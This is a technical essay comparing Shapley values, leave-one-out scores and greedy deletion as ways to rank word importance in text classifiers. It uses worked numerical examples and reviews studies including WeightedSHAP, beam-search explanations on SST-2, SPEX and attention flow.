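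A high insertion area therefore requires complementary words to arrive together early, and at least one word of a redundant pair to arrive late. A deletion curve follows a different rule:

deletion sum = the sum, over every set T, of (position of the first word of T to leave) × d(T)

A low sum is better here. Removing any one word of a complementary set cancels the set's dividend, so deleting one of its words early is enough to make the score fall quickly.

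The two greedy directions divide over this example:

| Ranking | Insertion sum (higher is better) | Deletion sum (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: moving, touching, funny | 11 | 8.5 |
| Largest-drop-first: moving, touching, funny | 11 | 8.5 |
| Smallest-drop-first: moving, funny, touching | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Largest-drop-first deletes "moving" first, which cancels the −1.5. "Touching" is then worth its full 2 points, so the method deletes it before "funny". Smallest-drop-first starts with "moving" still present, when "touching" is worth only 0.5, so it deletes "touching" first. The two methods rank "touching" and "funny" in opposite orders because only smallest-drop-first compares them while "moving" is in the text.

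The counterexample doesn't show that Shapley orders usually do badly on these tests. Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on house prices in Bangalore and electron collisions recorded at CERN, and KernelSHAP did best overall. They didn't include a greedy search, and neither dataset contained text.

### A negation

Complementary words produce the same kind of disagreement through a positive dividend. Suppose a model scores how strongly the text "not good film" supports a negative verdict. "Good" alone scores −5 because it is evidence against that verdict. "Not" alone scores 1, and "not good" scores 4. "Film" adds 0.5 to any text. The dividend of "not" and "good" together is 4 − 1 − (−5) = 8.

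| Word | Added to an empty text | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| good | −5 | −5 + 4 = −1 | −5 + 8 = 3 |
| film | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley ranking is "not", "film", "good". "Good" comes last because it lowers the score by 5 points on its own and gets credit for only half of the shared 8 points. In the full text, however, removing "good" lowers the score by 3 points.

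Smallest-drop-first deletes "film" first because that lowers the score by only 0.5. Removing "good" next would leave a score of 1, while removing "not" would leave −5, so it deletes "good". The resulting ranking is "not", "good", "film". "Not" was still in the text during both comparisons, so "good" was credited with the full 8 points each time.

Largest-drop-first deletes "not" first, which removes the shared dividend. "Good" is now evidence for the wrong verdict, so deleting it would raise the score from −4.5 to 0.5, while deleting "film" would lower it to −5. The method therefore deletes "film" next, and its ranking matches the Shapley ranking.

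A reader who sees only the order of the words could conclude from the Shapley ranking that "good" worked against the negative verdict, but from smallest-drop-first that it supported the verdict. Both conclusions are correct in some contexts, because "good" lowers the score whenever "not" is absent and raises it whenever "not" is present.

### Equal weight for every number of other words

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, attribute the problem to how Shapley values weight sets of the other features. Every set size gets the same total weight, from the empty set to the set of all other features. The leave-one-out score uses only the largest set.

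For a text of three words, the average part of a shared dividend that counts at each size is:

| Other words already present | Part of a pair's dividend | Part of a three-word dividend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last row contains the equal shares of the Shapley formula. Weighting every size equally is therefore equivalent to dividing every dividend equally. Kwon and Zou argue that this is a poor choice if some sizes are more informative about the prediction than others.

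Some researchers attribute the equal weights in Shapley values to the efficiency axiom, which requires the values to add up to the total change in score. They consider this axiom unnecessary for a ranking, because multiplying all the values by a positive constant breaks it without changing their order. This shows that a ranking doesn't need the correct total, but the axiom can still affect the order, because dropping it also permits other weights, which can put the features in a different order.

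#### Two features

To test a ranking, Kwon and Zou add features from the top and sum the absolute differences between the score after each addition and the full prediction. A lower total is better. This measure is close to sufficiency, but it also counts overshooting the full prediction as an error. They rank features by absolute value, so a large negative value ranks high.

One analysis covered linear models with two features, such as 1.5 times the first plus the second. The features had an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.2 or 0.6. In every setting, the Shapley value picked the wrong feature to add first for a range of inputs. The range was larger at the higher correlation.

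One such input has a first feature of 1 and a second feature of −2, and the correlation between the features is 0.6. The full prediction is −0.5. When a feature is missing, Kwon and Zou average over its likely values, given the features present. With only the first feature, the expected value of the second is 0.6, and the score is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. With only the second, the expected value of the first is −1.2, and the score is −1.8 − 2 = −3.8.

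| Feature | Shapley value | Leave-one-out score | Error if this is the only feature present |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Second | −3.2 | −2.6 | 3.3 |

The second feature has the larger Shapley value in absolute terms, but keeping only the first gives a prediction closer to the one made with both. With two features, the error from keeping one equals the absolute value of the other's leave-one-out score. So for any such model, keeping the feature ranked first by absolute leave-one-out score gives the smallest error.

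The two rankings reverse only when features are ranked by absolute value. If signs count, both columns of values put the first feature above the second, consistent with the rule that rankings of two words always agree. Many programs that display Shapley values sort them by absolute value, so an analyst who compares a Shapley ranking with a greedy one should check how each treats negative values.

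#### Why a linear model has interactions here

These features interact, even though a linear model adds up its inputs, because v depends on the removal rule. In the example, when only the first feature is present, it contributes its own 1.5 points and another 0.6 by changing the guess about the second feature. When the second feature is also present, its real value replaces the guess. The two features therefore share a dividend of −0.5 − 2.1 + 3.8 = 1.2.

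For any number of features with the same correlation ρ between each pair, and the same averages and spread as before, Kwon and Zou derive:

v(S) = the sum of (weight × value) for the features in S + [ ρ / (1 − ρ + ρ|S|) ] × (the sum of the values in S) × (the sum of the weights outside S)

The second part, the contribution of the guesses, multiplies a quantity that depends on the present features by one that depends on the absent features, so v isn't additive unless ρ is zero or these products cancel. Fumagalli and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing removal rules. For a linear model, replacing missing features with fixed values or averaging over their overall distribution creates no interactions, but conditional averaging does when the features are correlated.

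In a simulation with four features correlated at 0.9, one feature had no role in the outcome. Under conditional removal, all four still had similarly large effects when added to an empty input, because any one of them was enough to guess the others. Leave-one-out effects were small because the other three features could replace the missing one.

Filling in removed words has this effect. Suppose a model adds 10 points for "recommended", 6 for "fun" and nothing for "highly". If removed words are cut, v is additive and every method ranks "recommended" first, "fun" second and "highly" last. Now suppose a language model fills the gaps instead. When "highly" is present, it guesses "recommended" half the time, and all its other guesses add nothing. "Highly" alone then scores 5, and "highly recommended" still scores 10, so the pair has a dividend of −5.

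| Word | Shapley value, cutting | Shapley value, filling in | Leave-one-out score, filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommended | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| fun | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| highly | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

When a language model fills in the deleted words, largest-drop-first deletes "fun" first and ranks it above "recommended". The Shapley ranking and smallest-drop-first still put "recommended" at the top. The classifier is additive and stayed the same, so the interaction came entirely from the language model's guesses.

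#### A hundred features

Kwon and Zou next trained a linear model on 10,000 simulated examples with 100 equally correlated features, only 20 of which affected the outcome. They compared three rankings on 100 new examples, using exact formulas to avoid sampling noise. The ranking by leave-one-out scores recovered the prediction fastest, followed by the ranking by Shapley values and then the ranking by the effects of single features. The gap between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values was larger at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

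The set-up probably favours leave-one-out scores. For a linear model under conditional removal, a feature's leave-one-out score is its weight times the difference between its real value and the value predicted from the other features. The 80 features with no effect on the outcome should have weights close to zero after training, so their leave-one-out scores should also be close to zero. Shapley values can give these features credit because, in smaller sets, they help to predict the features that have been removed. This is why "highly" in the text example has a Shapley value of 2.5 points but a leave-one-out score of zero.

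#### Learned weights

WeightedSHAP replaces the equal weights with weights that it chooses for each input. It tries 13 candidates and keeps the one whose ranking gives the lowest total error. The candidates include the Shapley value, the leave-one-out score, the effect on an empty input, and intermediate versions that favour either small or large sets. In a follow-up on the simulated data at a correlation of 0.6, where Kwon and Zou estimated the marginal contributions, the results were:

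| Method | Total prediction error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP is guaranteed to do at least as well as the Shapley value on the error in the table, because it selects by that error and the Shapley value is one of its candidates. But its error was roughly half that of either fixed method, so the best weighting must have differed between inputs.

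Tests that compare predictions with the true outcomes are better evidence, because WeightedSHAP didn't use that comparison to select its weights. On a dataset about aircraft wing sections, the model's mean squared error was 0.53 with the ten features that WeightedSHAP ranked highest, and the Shapley order never reached an error that low. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features were enough for an AUC of 0.995, and the Shapley order stayed below that throughout. AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes, and 1 is perfect. Choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds per fraud case, after 20.7 seconds to estimate the marginal contributions.

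These datasets contained numbers, not text. Kwon and Zou had tripled the number of features by adding ones that were correlated with the originals but had no direct link to the outcome, which made redundancy more common. They compared WeightedSHAP with Shapley values and one other attribution method, but not with greedy deletion.

Kwon and Zou prefer a mixture of set sizes partly because leave-one-out scores had the largest relative estimation error in their simulations. That error can't come from sampling sets, because a leave-one-out score involves only one set of other features. It comes from the second model they trained to predict scores for incomplete inputs. Estimation error is less of a concern for text, because if words are cut or masked and the text model is deterministic, two runs of the model give the leave-one-out score exactly.

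### Can leave-one-out scores be Shapley values?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) make the much stronger claim that leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values for any value function, except in a degenerate case. The additive value functions above contradict this, so the proof must contain an error.

The proof divides the orders in the Shapley formula into two groups. In one order out of every n, word i comes last, and its marginal contribution is its leave-one-out score. This gives:

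φ(i) = A(i) + (leave-one-out score of i) / n

Here A(i) is the part that comes from all the other orders. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that at least one word changes the score of some version of the text that is also missing other words. They conclude that A(i) isn't zero for this word and that its Shapley value therefore can't equal its leave-one-out score.

Neither step follows. Word i may raise the score of some sets and lower the score of others, so A(i) can be zero even when the assumption holds. More importantly, the Shapley value can equal the leave-one-out score when A(i) is not zero. This happens whenever A(i) is (n − 1)/n times the leave-one-out score. In the three-word review, "funny" meets the assumption because it adds 4 points to every text. Its A(i) is 8/3 and its leave-one-out score divided by 3 is 4/3, so its Shapley value is 4, the same as its leave-one-out score.

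Shapley values and leave-one-out scores can also differ when every word changes the score only if all the other words are present. Each word's Shapley value is then its leave-one-out score divided by n, the number of words. If "must see" scores 5 and neither word scores anything alone, each word has a leave-one-out score of 5 and a Shapley value of 2.5. The two values are equal only if both are zero.

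#### The claim about attention flow

The main result of the same paper also conflicts with the claim. Attention flow treats a transformer's attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow through the network. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define v(S) as the flow that passes through the tokens in S, and calculate the flow only once, on the whole network. Blocking a token therefore removes only that token's flow. This makes v additive, so each token's flow is both its Shapley value and its leave-one-out score.

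*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) similarly defines v(S) as the sum of the flows of the tokens in S, for transformers with a separate encoder and decoder. Any list of scores becomes a list of Shapley values if v is defined as their sum. The scores then satisfy the Shapley axioms for that v, but they don't show how the model's output would change if words were missing.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) also note in *Generalized Attention Flow* that the largest flow often isn't unique. Different ways of routing the same total through the network can give a token different shares, so attention flow may not assign it a definite value. They add a term to the calculation so that it has only one solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values.

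Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are still right that the two measures usually differ, and their warning about leave-one-out scores holds. If the score records only whether the model's answer is correct, removing a word from a correctly answered text either makes the answer wrong or leaves it correct, so every word scores 1 or 0. A greedy ranking based on such a score would have to break many ties in its early rounds.

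#### The exact condition

Dividends give the correct condition. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value of word i are equal exactly when

the sum, over every set T that contains i, of (1 − 1/|T|) × d(T) = 0

An additive v satisfies this condition because all its shared dividends are zero. Shared dividends can also cancel each other. Suppose three words have dividends of 5, 4 and 3 on their own, −2 for each pair, and 3 for all three together. Each word belongs to two pairs and the triple, so the condition gives ½ × (−4) + ⅔ × 3 = 0 for each word.

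| Word | Score alone | Score of the other two words | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 9 − 5 = 4 | 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 |
| b | 4 | 6 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 |
| c | 3 | 7 | 9 − 7 = 2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |

The two columns on the right are identical, although v is not additive, because "a" and "b" score 7 together and 9 separately. The claim therefore fails for value functions with interactions as well as for additive ones. Such exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model.

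In this example, both greedy directions also give the Shapley ranking. That isn't guaranteed for longer texts, because deleting a word can remove some of the dividends that balanced each other. For instance, four words, a, b, c and d, could have individual dividends of 10, 9, 8 and 7. The pairs (a, b) and (c, d) each have a dividend of 5, and the pairs (a, c) and (b, d) each have −5. Each word is in one pair with a positive dividend and one with an equal negative dividend, so the shared dividends cancel. Each word's leave-one-out score and Shapley value therefore equal its own dividend, and the Shapley ranking is a, b, c, d.

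Largest-drop-first deletes "a" first. This removes the 5 points that "b" shared with "a" and the −5 that "c" shared with "a". The drop for "b" is now 9 − 5 = 4, the drop for "c" is 8 + 5 = 13, and the drop for "d" is still 7. The method deletes "c" next, followed by "b" and "d", so the greedy ranking is a, c, b, d. The two rankings diverge even though the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values of the full text are identical.

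## What has been measured on text models

Constructed value functions show that Shapley values and greedy deletion can disagree, but not how often or how much they disagree on real text. The closest direct comparison comes from Zhou and Shah, who built an explanation method that searches for the ranking with the best deletion and insertion curves, then tested it against SHAP and four other methods on one sentiment classifier.

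### Beam search and SHAP on film reviews

The classifier was RoBERTa-base, trained on SST-2. The test sentences had 19 words on average, and the researchers removed words by cutting them from the text. Their beam search maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which is higher when a ranking does well on both measures. The search normally keeps 100 partial rankings at each step, but they also tried keeping fewer.

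| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 100 | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| Beam search, width 1 | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.697 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Simple gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

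Most of the advantage came from searching at all, and widening the beam added little. A beam of width 1 took 0.38 seconds, compared with 4.37 for width 100 and 4.75 for LIME. SHAP ranked third among the methods, well ahead of sorting once by leave-one-out score.

### What a beam of width 1 chooses

With a width of 1, beam search is a greedy algorithm, but it isn't pure deletion in either direction. If T is the set of words already ranked, the next word is the i that maximises

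v(T with i) − v(N without T and i)

Each step adds the word that gives the highest value for the score when only the ranked words remain minus the score when they are all missing. In the review "great, superb, funny", choosing "great" or "superb" first gives 10 − 14 = −4, while choosing "funny" gives 4 − 10 = −6. If the tie goes to "great", adding "superb" next gives 10 − 4 = 6, while adding "funny" gives 14 − 10 = 4. The resulting order, "great", "superb", "funny", is the Shapley ranking, whereas largest-drop-first puts "funny" at the top.

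Dividends explain the match. Adding word i to T raises the first term by the word's own dividend and those it shares with words in T. Removing it from the other words lowers the second term by its own dividend and those it shares with the unranked words. If no dividend belongs to more than two words, the total change is

2 × d(i) + the sum of all the pair dividends that contain i = 2 × φ(i)

This total doesn't depend on T, so without interactions among three or more words, a beam of width 1 always returns the exact Shapley ranking, apart from ties. That ranking also has the largest possible difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

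Redundant pairs and simple two-word negations can't explain the gap of 0.142 between SHAP and the wide search, because exact Shapley values would have matched the search in those cases. If both methods used the same removal rule, the gap must come from interactions among three or more words or from errors in SHAP's estimates. Zhou and Shah don't separate these causes, but estimation error is plausible because Yang and colleagues found that Shapley estimates for text can change greatly between random seeds. The table is therefore weak evidence about how exact Shapley values would perform.

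### A method that optimises its own test

Beam search was also the only method in the table that optimised the score in the last column, so it was almost guaranteed to come first there if the search worked. Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable when an explanation can be found by optimising the metric directly, and they show that the common deletion tests are solvable.

Some explanation methods get the best possible score on a metric without any search. Leave-one-out scores do this if the metric is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. They also do it if the metric is the correlation between an explanation's values and the drops in the model's output when single words are removed, because those drops are the leave-one-out scores.

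Conversely, any explanation method can become a metric if researchers score other methods by their distance from it. With exact Shapley values as the reference, a SHAP estimate with enough samples would score best and beam search would usually score worse. High comprehensiveness shows that a ranking is good at lowering the model's score through deletion, but it doesn't show that deletion is the right standard.

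Zhou and Shah conclude from this that researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality have no reason to use a method designed for something else and hope that it scores well. But they recognise that a method built for one metric may exploit that metric's details, so they also tested the search in other ways.

### Other deletion tests

Three of the additional measurements are useful here:

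| Method | Decisions flipped by removing the top word | Share of words removed before the decision flips | Rank correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Random ranking | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

In a 19-word sentence, the share in the second column is about five words for beam search and seven for SHAP. This share isn't an independent check, because it and comprehensiveness are different summaries of the same sequence of deletions.

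The leave-one-out row shows the drawback of ranking words once instead of rescoring them after each deletion. The first deletion is the best available, but changing the decision takes more deletions than with SHAP.

A fourth test adds words from the least important to the most important and measures how steadily the score rises. The random ranking came first, with a correlation of 0.599. Zhou and Shah traced this odd result to a flaw in the test. A good ranking puts words that oppose the prediction at the bottom. These words enter first and lower the score before the supporting words raise it, and the test penalises this initial fall.

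### Noise in the ranking

A search could also rank a word highly because of a quirk in the model, where deleting the word causes a large drop in one partial sentence but has little effect in most others. SHAP and LIME reduce this risk by using many partial sentences.

Zhou and Shah tested whether the search depended on a few exact sequences by adding random noise to the ranks and measuring the results again. If it did, small changes in order should have ruined its scores. Its comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of the other methods, but remained the highest even when the noise had a standard deviation of four ranks, which is large for a 19-word sentence.

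They also compared the attributions with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search had the second-highest average correlation, after LIME. This comparison assumes that the classifier mainly uses words with strong sentiment, which is plausible for film reviews but not certain. Neither check showed severe exploitation of the model, although the noise test still used deletion scores to judge the rankings.

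### Planted evidence

A stronger test uses a model whose evidence is known in advance. Zhou and Shah replaced the reviews' labels with random ones, so the original words no longer predicted the labels. They then edited the texts to match the new labels. Models trained on the edited reviews could do well only by using the edits.

They made three kinds of change:

- a single word at the beginning or end, such as "terrible" for one label and "excellent" for the other;
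- a whole sentence at the beginning or end, such as "Not worth the money!" or "This is a great movie!";
- replacements throughout the text, such as changing every article to "a" for one label and to "the" for the other.

In the symmetric version, both classes received changes. In the asymmetric version, only the positive class did. Precision is the share of planted words among the top-ranked words, counting as many top words as there are planted ones:

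| Planted evidence | SHAP | LIME | Leave-one-out | Beam search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, symmetric | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Single word, asymmetric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Sentence, symmetric | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Sentence, asymmetric | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Replacements, symmetric | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
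| Replacements, asymmetric | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Beam search led most clearly when only positive texts contained an added sentence. Removing that sentence leaves a text that looks like the negative class, so deletion recreates the contrast the model learned. Even in this setting, LIME and the simple gradient did better than beam search when methods were scored by the position of the lowest-ranked planted word. SHAP did very badly on this measure, typically ranking at least one planted word near the bottom.

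SHAP had the highest precision on replacements. Deleting "the" doesn't replace it with "a", so the deletion search never tests the contrast between the two classes. Redundancy is probably another reason. Replacements changed 27 per cent of the words on average, and when so many words carry the same evidence, removing one leaves plenty behind. Leave-one-out scores were far less precise than SHAP, which also compares texts with many of the other planted words missing.

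These results avoid the circularity of deletion scores because the evaluator knows which words were planted. However, the test counts every planted word as correct, including replacement candidates that already had the right form. A model could classify the texts accurately from the commas alone, and an explanation that correctly left out the articles would then lose marks. The differences between SHAP and the search on replacements are also small, and the evidence comes from artificial patterns in short reviews.

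### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

The last column of the table of deletion tests also directly measures agreement between explanation methods, using Spearman correlations calculated for each sentence and averaged over the test set. The correlation between SHAP and leave-one-out scores was 0.369, so the two rankings partly agreed but often ordered words differently. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the SHAP estimates.

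Zhou and Shah didn't test pure greedy deletion, which rescores the remaining words after every removal, so their results don't measure how well it agrees with Shapley values. They also don't report a correlation between SHAP and beam search. It can't be inferred from the correlation of 0.438 between beam search and leave-one-out scores, because two rankings can each correlate moderately with a third and still disagree with one another.

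### How many interactions long texts contain

Apart from ties and estimation error, the two rankings can disagree only when words interact. Two studies estimated these interactions in texts with hundreds of words, where checking every set of words is impossible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the approach, and *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation it needs.

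Both studies describe v with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. Each set of words T has a coefficient F(T). To calculate the score of a text, F(T) is added if an even number of the words in T are present and subtracted if an odd number are. The three-word review has these coefficients:

| Set | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Empty set | 9.5 |
| great | −2.5 |
| superb | −2.5 |
| funny | −2 |
| great, superb | −2.5 |
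| The other three sets | 0 |

With all the words present, the score is 9.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 14. Butler and colleagues give the conversion to Shapley values:

φ(i) = −2 × the sum, over every set T that contains i and has an odd number of words, of F(T) / |T|

"Great" has a Shapley value of −2 × −2.5 = 5. The coefficient for the pair does not affect this value because the pair has an even number of words. The leave-one-out score does include that coefficient, which cancels the 5 points and leaves zero.

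SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, which is designed to recover a message from a noisy signal. It then decodes the large coefficients from the model's outputs. ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, trains a collection of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and reads the coefficients from the trees. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the model.

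The assumption held well in the tests. For film reviews of 256 to 512 words, scored by DistilBERT, about 200 coefficients predicted the model's output as accurately as the full set extracted from the trees. That is fewer than one coefficient per word, so many of the words can't have their own. A complete ranking still has to include those words, and small errors could easily determine their order.

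The large coefficients were also mostly hierarchical. If a set of three words had a large coefficient, the pairs inside it usually did too. Butler and colleagues removed one word at a time from each set with a large coefficient and measured how often the smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. The average stayed above 80 per cent for both film reviews and captioned images.

Interacting words may still have no effect on their own in an empty text. Suppose "must see" adds 5 points but neither word adds anything alone. The Fourier coefficients are 1.25 for the empty set, −1.25 for each word and 1.25 for the pair, which is a perfect hierarchy. Each word has a coefficient because it matters on average over all versions of the text, including those where the other word is present. A method that averages over many contexts can therefore detect such words.

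### Why SHAP predicted masked texts badly

Both studies used R² to measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are masked. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method that always predicts the average output. Butler and colleagues cite the SPEX experiments as showing that SHAP can have an R² below 0, which means it predicts less accurately than that constant average.

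A negative R² is weak evidence against the ranking. In the earlier review "great, superb, excellent, funny", the Shapley values are 3.3 for each synonym and 4 for "funny". Adding up the values of the words present gives an R² of −0.39 over all 16 versions of the text. The best additive model has an R² of 0.58, with 2.5 for each synonym, 4 for "funny" and a constant that isn't tied to the score of the empty text. Both models rank "funny" first and the three synonyms equal second.

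Shapley values do badly on this test because they must sum to the difference between the model's scores for the full and empty texts. When three redundant words share 10 points, the predicted score for a text with only one of them is far too low. This error lowers their result on the test, even though it doesn't affect the order of the words.

For this reason, the comparison with LASSO is more useful than the comparison with SHAP. LASSO fits an additive model but sets the effects of unimportant words to zero. In the experiments by Butler and colleagues, LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of masked texts grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving and was about 15 to 25 per cent more accurate on average. This is good evidence that interactions account for a substantial part of these models' behaviour.

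### Removal tests on long texts

Both studies also ran removal tests, because prediction accuracy doesn't determine which words to remove. They used each explanation to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the actual change. Kang and colleagues used DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. For Llama, the score was based on the probability of the model's original answer. The features were words for DROP and sentences for HotpotQA.

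On long inputs, removing the features SPEX selected changed the model's output more than removing those selected by SHAP, LIME and other methods that give each feature one number. On inputs with 32 to 63 features, SPEX was also compared with methods that score small groups of features. On both question-answering datasets it did better than these methods, and on film reviews it did about as well as those limited to pairs. The plots show only the best-performing alternatives, so they don't establish how far SHAP fell behind.

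Butler and colleagues found that the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 per cent more than those chosen by LASSO. They didn't include Shapley values in this test. They write in the main text that they used Llama models with eight billion parameters for the question-answering experiments, but in the appendix they list the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the size of the model is uncertain.

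Neither method produces a greedy ranking, because both can choose a completely new set for each value of r. The tests also count increases and decreases in the score equally, so a high result may come from removing words that opposed the prediction. The tests support a narrower conclusion, that knowing about interactions helps to find influential sets of words.

Full greedy deletion would need 45,150 scores for a 300-word review. SPEX used 35,328 for a text of this length, and the ProxySPEX experiments used between about 4,900 and 19,700. Leave-one-out needs 300, but neither study included it as a comparison.

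### What single scores leave out

One SPEX example uses a modified trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and the question is whether to pull a lever to divert it. In this version, the trolley is heading away from them. When asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, GPT-4o mini incorrectly answered false 92.1 per cent of the time.

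SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative values. SPEX found a negative interaction among these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the combination resembles the original puzzle and that the model may have overfitted to it. The Shapley values include part of this effect but don't show that the words acted as a group. This is one example, and the explanation is a hypothesis about the model's training.

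In the HotpotQA dataset, people marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so methods can be compared by how many of those sentences they find. Finding them is a form of context attribution, which traces an answer to parts of the text the model received. SPEX found more of the marked sentences than two methods that score groups of up to three sentences, one of them based on Shapley values. However, the model may not have used the sentences that people marked. The comparison also didn't include ordinary Shapley rankings of single sentences or leave-one-out scores.

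### Prompts to small language models

Shilpika and colleagues compared a leave-one-out method with a method related to Shapley values on language models. They tested their own leave-one-out score, which averages over replacements for the missing token, against LIME, occlusion, two gradient-based methods and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives. They used seven prompts and six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

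They scored each explanation on comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and how well it predicted the effects of random changes to the prompt. In most cases, their leave-one-out score was the best or close to it. This is encouraging for a method that considers only one removal at a time, but seven prompts are too few to rank the methods in general.

The comparison also provides little evidence about Shapley values as an average over sets of words. Its Shapley method was Gradient SHAP, which averages the model's sensitivity to each token at points between a neutral input and the real one. Gradient SHAP never scores the texts that remain after removing different sets of words, so a poor result could come from this approximation rather than from Shapley values themselves.

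Two follow-up experiments tested the leave-one-out scores by changing the prompt. In the first, the researchers replaced each token with its likely alternatives and had the model respond again. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores produced more varied responses than replacing tokens with scores near zero. In the second, they changed "Passage", the word with a negative score in the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct prompt, to "Sentence". The answer became more coherent, as expected from the negative score. Both experiments changed one token at a time, which is the case where leave-one-out scores should work best.

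Shilpika and colleagues also point out that log-probabilities can vary slightly between runs on a graphics processor, even when the model produces the same text. The cause is rounding, since parallel calculations may add numbers in different orders. These differences should hardly affect a Shapley average, but they could decide which word greedy deletion removes when two are nearly tied.

### Rescoring after other removals

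None of these language-model studies compares a Shapley ranking with a greedy ranking that rescores words after each deletion, so they don't measure how often the two agree on a current language model. Singh and Hakkani-Tür do rescore after each deletion when they prune reasoning tokens, but they don't use Shapley values.

*From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much rescoring can change. It examines LLaVA and Qwen3.5, two models that process images along with text. These models divide an image into tokens, and deleting some of them saves computation. For 2,374 examples, the researchers selected the quarter of the image tokens with the smallest effects when deleted alone. They then ranked these tokens by how much restoring each one would help when 25, 50 or 75 per cent of all the image tokens were missing.

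| Change from 25 to 75 per cent missing | LLaVA | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.872 | 0.936 |
| Share of the top quarter replaced | 30.8% | 19.6% |

The rankings were similar overall, but many tokens moved into or out of the top quarter. When He and colleagues used an additive measure instead, in which a token's effect can't depend on the other tokens, the rankings didn't change. This confirms that the changes came from interactions between deletions.

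The percentages can't be applied to words because the experiment measured distortion in the output of one attention layer, rather than a change in the model's answer, and ranked only tokens that had little effect on their own. But its method would work for text, and the table gives a reason to report the overlap among the top words as well as a correlation over the whole ranking.

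## Arguments over which ranking is right

Measurements can show how far two rankings differ, but choosing between them requires a view of what a ranking is for.

One argument for Shapley values is that they satisfy the axioms, so words with the same role, such as "great" and "superb", get equal values. Another is that they are averages and aren't computed in rounds, so a near-tie in an early round can't change the rest of the result. The argument for deletion is that each step describes an edit that someone can make and check. Anyone can delete "funny" from "great, superb, funny" and see the score fall from 14 to 10. Nobody can confirm with a single edit that "great" is worth 5 points, because adding it always raises the score by either 10 or 0.

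### What a user wants to know

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers three reasons for wanting an explanation. People may feel entitled to a reason for a decision, want to know how to get a different decision, or want to judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the full text scored differently from an empty one, a question few readers of a review would ask. Each deletion compares a text with and without one word, which is a more natural comparison. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to average every possible comparison, because people find some more meaningful than others.

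Their example is a beetle that grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. This beetle has both. If long wings score 1, the Shapley value is 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, while the leave-one-out scores are 1, 0 and 0. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because the wings would not have grown without it. Kumar and colleagues see this as conflicting with dividing credit among the causes. But temperature ranks first on both measures, so the example challenges the sizes of the Shapley values more than their order.

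A Shapley value can mislead someone who wants a different outcome. If a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the feature has a Shapley value of +2. That person might try to raise x further, but this would lower the score, because 2 is the maximum. Deletion scores are more useful to someone who plans to delete words, though they don't show what would happen if another word replaced a deleted one.

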